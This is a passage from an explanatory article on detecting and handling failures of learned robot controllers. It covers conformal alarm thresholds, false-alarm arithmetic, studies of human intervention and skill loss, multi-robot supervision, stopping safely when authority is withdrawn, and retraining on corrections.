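If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, a value of 8 is three standard deviations from the average and scores three squared, or 9. The squared Mahalanobis distance extends this score to many numbers at once, allowing for how they vary together. However, an unusual input doesn't always lead to failure. For example, the robot may cope well with a new tablecloth.

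Engineers can train several networks on the same demonstrations and compare their outputs, which tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree elsewhere. Seligmann and colleagues cite earlier work that used such disagreement to call in an expert. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) instead draw many plans from one network and measure how scattered they are. Their measure, entropy, stays fairly low if the plans form two tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, where either choice may be fine.

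**Inconsistent plans.** The vision-language-action model π0 plans 50 movements, carries out five, then plans again. The 45 unused movements overlap with the new plan, so a detector can measure how much the two plans differ. This takes almost no extra computing. However, a frozen robot's plans can be perfectly consistent, so *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also uses the size of the planned movements.

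A robot can call for help when it stops making progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) describe a hand-coded rule that makes an exploring robot do this if it moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, or if the explored area doesn't grow for 10 seconds. For tasks where progress is harder to measure, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. That system detects failures as they happen and doesn't try to predict them.

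### What conformal prediction guarantees

Each detector produces a score, and engineers must choose the threshold above which it calls a person. Conformal prediction, which the prover NNV uses to estimate a network's outputs, can set this threshold from past successful runs. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest of these as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same mix of situations, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. With n recorded runs, the chance is 1/(n + 1).

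The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. Like NNV's probabilities, it holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust to changed conditions.

Römer and colleagues tested their detector on three simulated and two real tasks. The detector combines a score for unusual inputs with one for scattered plans. The table shows three versions of it.

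| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varies during the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Simpler, outside the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, fixed | 93% | 57% | 20% |

In the first row, the guarantee should have kept false alarms to about 5.5% on average, but the actual figure was 16%. The most likely reason is that the researchers deliberately changed objects or layouts in some of the test runs, and the guarantee doesn't cover successful runs under new conditions. They also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, although the guarantee strictly requires separate ones. For each real task they had only ten of these runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

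The alarm times don't show how much warning a person would get, because they are measured from the start of the run rather than back from the mistake. Ma and colleagues marked by hand when each failing robot first clearly went off course. At their detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average mistake, but individual alarms may still have come too late.

Their results depended heavily on the controller. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version of the detector scored a failing moment above a normal one 90.5% of the time with π0 but only 66.5% with another model, OpenVLA, where guessing would give 50%. It did little better than chance at telling whether a whole OpenVLA run would fail. Seligmann and colleagues found similar differences on a real task with cups. Their detector's precision (the share of alarms that are real), averaged over all thresholds,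 was 0.93 with one controller and 0.63 with another. A factory that changes its controller can't assume the old detector will still work.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 cycles, and its detector catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good cycles. The detector catches nine of the ten failures and flags about 49 of the 990 good cycles. If the robot calls a person for each flag, it makes about 58 calls, and about 85% of them are false alarms. At 13 seconds per cycle, someone gets a call roughly every four minutes.

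In general, if p is the failure rate, d the share of failures caught and f the share of good cycles flagged, the share of calls that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Failure rate | Failures caught | Good cycles flagged | Calls per 1,000 cycles | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 51 | 98% |
| 1% | 72% | 16% | 166 | 96% |
| 1% | 91% | 35% | 356 | 97% |
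| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 18 | 50% |

The second row shows that when the robot is better, each alarm is less likely to be real. The third and fourth rows use Römer and colleagues' figures, which may be too pessimistic for a factory where conditions rarely change. For half the alarms to be real, as in the last row, the detector can flag only about one good cycle in 110. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal prediction takes at least 109 successful calibration runs.

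Operators who get mostly false calls may start to ignore them. To reduce false calls, the robot can back off and try again, and call only if the alarm repeats. If the alarms were independent, this would cut false calls from 5% to 0.25% of good cycles. But whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a shadow, may still be there on the second attempt. Retrying is also a bad idea if the first attempt may have bent a pin.

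### Does the person's help make a difference?

Jiang, Paris and colleagues had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real Boston Dynamics Spot while it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly. When it got stuck, they could place a waypoint on a map to guide it. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by the hand-coded rule, and one with alerts from a network that had learned when to send them. Training had rewarded the network for alerts that led to useful help and penalized it for those that didn't.

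| | No alerts | Hand-coded rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time wasn't statistically significant. Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful and nine useless alerts per session with the rule, against seven and four with the network. The network's main benefit was fewer interruptions. People didn't trust the network more, and they rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. The researchers suggest that the rule's triggers, such as the robot stopping, matched what people already expected. People can also work out in advance when the rule will trigger an alert, but they can't do this for the network.

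With these recovery times, calling a person can't replace an automatic guard. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers 2.75 m in 11 seconds, so the robot has to stop before it calls for help. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that early warnings account for how long the user needs to adjust, but this only helps if the detector can predict the failure that far ahead.

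Human intervention does not always improve a robot's performance. In Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next. Novices stepped in earliest, and their help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone. More experienced people waited longer and helped more. In one tunnel, the robot did better without anyone's help.

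Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8, and those in between 4.2. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred a robot that asks for help. There were only five experienced participants, so the comparison between groups is rough, but it gives reason not to assume that whoever takes over will improve matters.

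Even a skilled person can miss something that the controls don't show. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports a test in which an experienced operator took over by remote control after a simulated tool failure and tightened the bolt by hand. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the failed trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice.

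### Reliable robots leave people out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the practice people need to be able to take over. They need manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what is wrong, and both come from practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. People also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so mainly when something unusual has happened.

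Designers can make this worse by automating every task they can. Bainbridge warns that this leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and perhaps little support for them (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018).

If a robot fails once in 1,000 cycles of 13 seconds each, its operator has a real failure to deal with every 3.6 hours. If it fails once in 100,000 cycles, the gap is 361 hours, or about nine 40-hour weeks, so someone working full time would see only five or six failures a year.

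Besides lacking practice, people lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) defines situation awareness as perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had an expert system help people with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively watching. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same thing is happening to programmers who review code written by AI.

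That suggests several remedies:

- **Regular manual work.** An operator could do 20 insertions by remote control each week, which takes minutes. This keeps up manual skill but gives little practice at diagnosing rare faults.
- **Simulated failures.** EOD COE recommends virtual reality for rehearsing bomb disposal, along with preserving manual skills. Simulations can include rare faults, but only those that somebody thought of.
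- **Shared decisions.** The person could approve each main step, as in Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues' experiment with suggested movements. This fits Endsley and Kiris's findings best, but it takes too much time for a robot that inserts a plug every few seconds, and people may approve suggestions without looking.
- **Better alerts.** An alert could cover all three parts of situation awareness: "Plug jammed 3 mm out; probably twisted; arm will hold at 5 N until you take over." A hand-coded routine can fill in much of this from its own variables, but a learned one needs extra software to work it out.

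The Spot study supports giving alerts to busy novices, but its ten-minute sessions were too short to test whether people stay skilled over months. Practice is still the most direct remedy for lost manual skill, and it costs little compared with the robot.

### One person, many robots

If robots rarely fail, one person might be able to supervise many of them. If each robot needs help for T seconds in every A seconds of operation, the operator of N robots is busy for a fraction NT/A of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies this formula to measurements of single robots during training. For ten robots, it estimates that the operator would be busy 8.5% of the time with the easiest of four tasks and 30.8% with the hardest, which involved test tubes.

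As noted in the paper, such averages don't show when calls arrive together. At the test-tube rate, each robot needs help about 3.1% of the time. If the robots fail independently, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help when a robot calls is 1 − 0.969⁹, or about 25%. A robot can wait its turn only if it can hold its position safely, which it can't do while gripping someone's sleeve.

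Robots running the same network may fail at the same time. If sunlight through a window confuses all ten, they may all call for help at once. If each needs 42 seconds of help, the last would wait more than six minutes. Copies of a hand-coded routine have this problem too, but engineers can more easily find out which sensor readings would stop the routine.

Calls for help also interrupt whatever the person was doing, and adding people helps only if the work is shared sensibly. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a system that assigns each failure of a nursing robot to a remote or local operator, who then has to pause other work. Twenty people took part, working in pairs.

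How many robots one person can supervise depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave. Sudden changes in the number may also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of simulated drones and reported the color of one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, but when the number jumped by eight, accuracy fell below its level at a steady number. After small reductions, people still felt the strain of the larger group. Spotting a missing drone is much simpler than rescuing a robot, so these results suggest only that a supervisor shouldn't suddenly take over a colleague's whole fleet.

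### When permission ends in mid-task

A robot may also have to stop because a supervisor withdraws its authority to act. The supervisor might cancel an order, or learn that a batch of parts is faulty, while the arm is halfway through an insertion. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorized. A guard that checks only for collisions would let the robot finish the canceled job.

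But stopping dead isn't always right either, because a half-finished physical action can create a hazard of its own. Without one of Gill-Lakhowal's approved exit states, even setting the part down is an action that nobody has authorized. For a hand-coded insertion routine, engineers could write one exit per stage:

- Approach: stop and hold the plug.
- Search: stop pressing, lift the plug clear and hold it.
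- Insert: stop pushing and keep hold of the plug until a person decides whether to pull it out.

A learned controller may have no such stages, so its exits have to depend on what other software can measure, such as whether the gripper is closed and how hard the plug is pressing. Some factories already define exits under the PackML and ISA-88 standards, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking what those definitions cover.

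The robot also has to stop quickly when its permission to move is withdrawn. The controller ACT outputs 3.3 seconds of movement at a time. If the software checks for permission only before each new output, the arm may keep moving for up to 3.3 seconds after losing it. The check therefore belongs in the lower layer that drives the motors, where it can interrupt a movement.

To test all this, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authority at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random tests can miss short stages. If the plug is partly inserted for only 0.2 seconds of a ten-second cycle, each test has a 2% chance of hitting that stage, and there is a 13% chance that 100 tests all miss it. Testers can avoid this with a hand-coded routine by withdrawing authority in each named stage. For a learned routine, they can withdraw it when a measured force or depth crosses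 a chosen value, but they may not know which values matter.

### Turning corrections into training data

Engineers can add recordings of rescues to the training data, as Luo and colleagues did with corrections during insertion training. These recordings are valuable because they show what a person did in situations the robot couldn't handle. But if the detector misses one failure in ten, the missed failures produce no corrections and stay underrepresented in the data. If novices take over, the network may also learn from interventions that didn't help. Someone should at least check that the task succeeded after each correction before using it.

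Engineers have to test the controller again after retraining it. Repeating the 3,000 failure-free trials that support a 99.9% success rate takes about 11 hours at 13 seconds per trial. Replaying situations where the robot previously called for a person is a sensible first check, as long as engineers keep some of those situations out of the training data.

The alarm also needs rechecking after the controller is retrained. Its threshold came from the old controller's successful runs, and retraining can change the internal numbers and planned movements that the detector scores. Collecting 109 new successful runs takes about 24 minutes at the same pace, much less than retesting the controller, but those runs measure only the false-alarm rate. To check that the detector still catches failures, engineers need new failures, which become harder to collect as the robot improves.

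With a hand-coded routine, an engineer might respond to the same rescues by adding a rule, such as "if the plug jams twice, turn it by 2° and try again". Frequent small corrections like this take less work to verify because the results for other stages often still hold, provided that someone can work out what the rule should be. A team with a learned controller has more reason to collect corrections for weeks or months and retrain once, with people handling the known failures until then.
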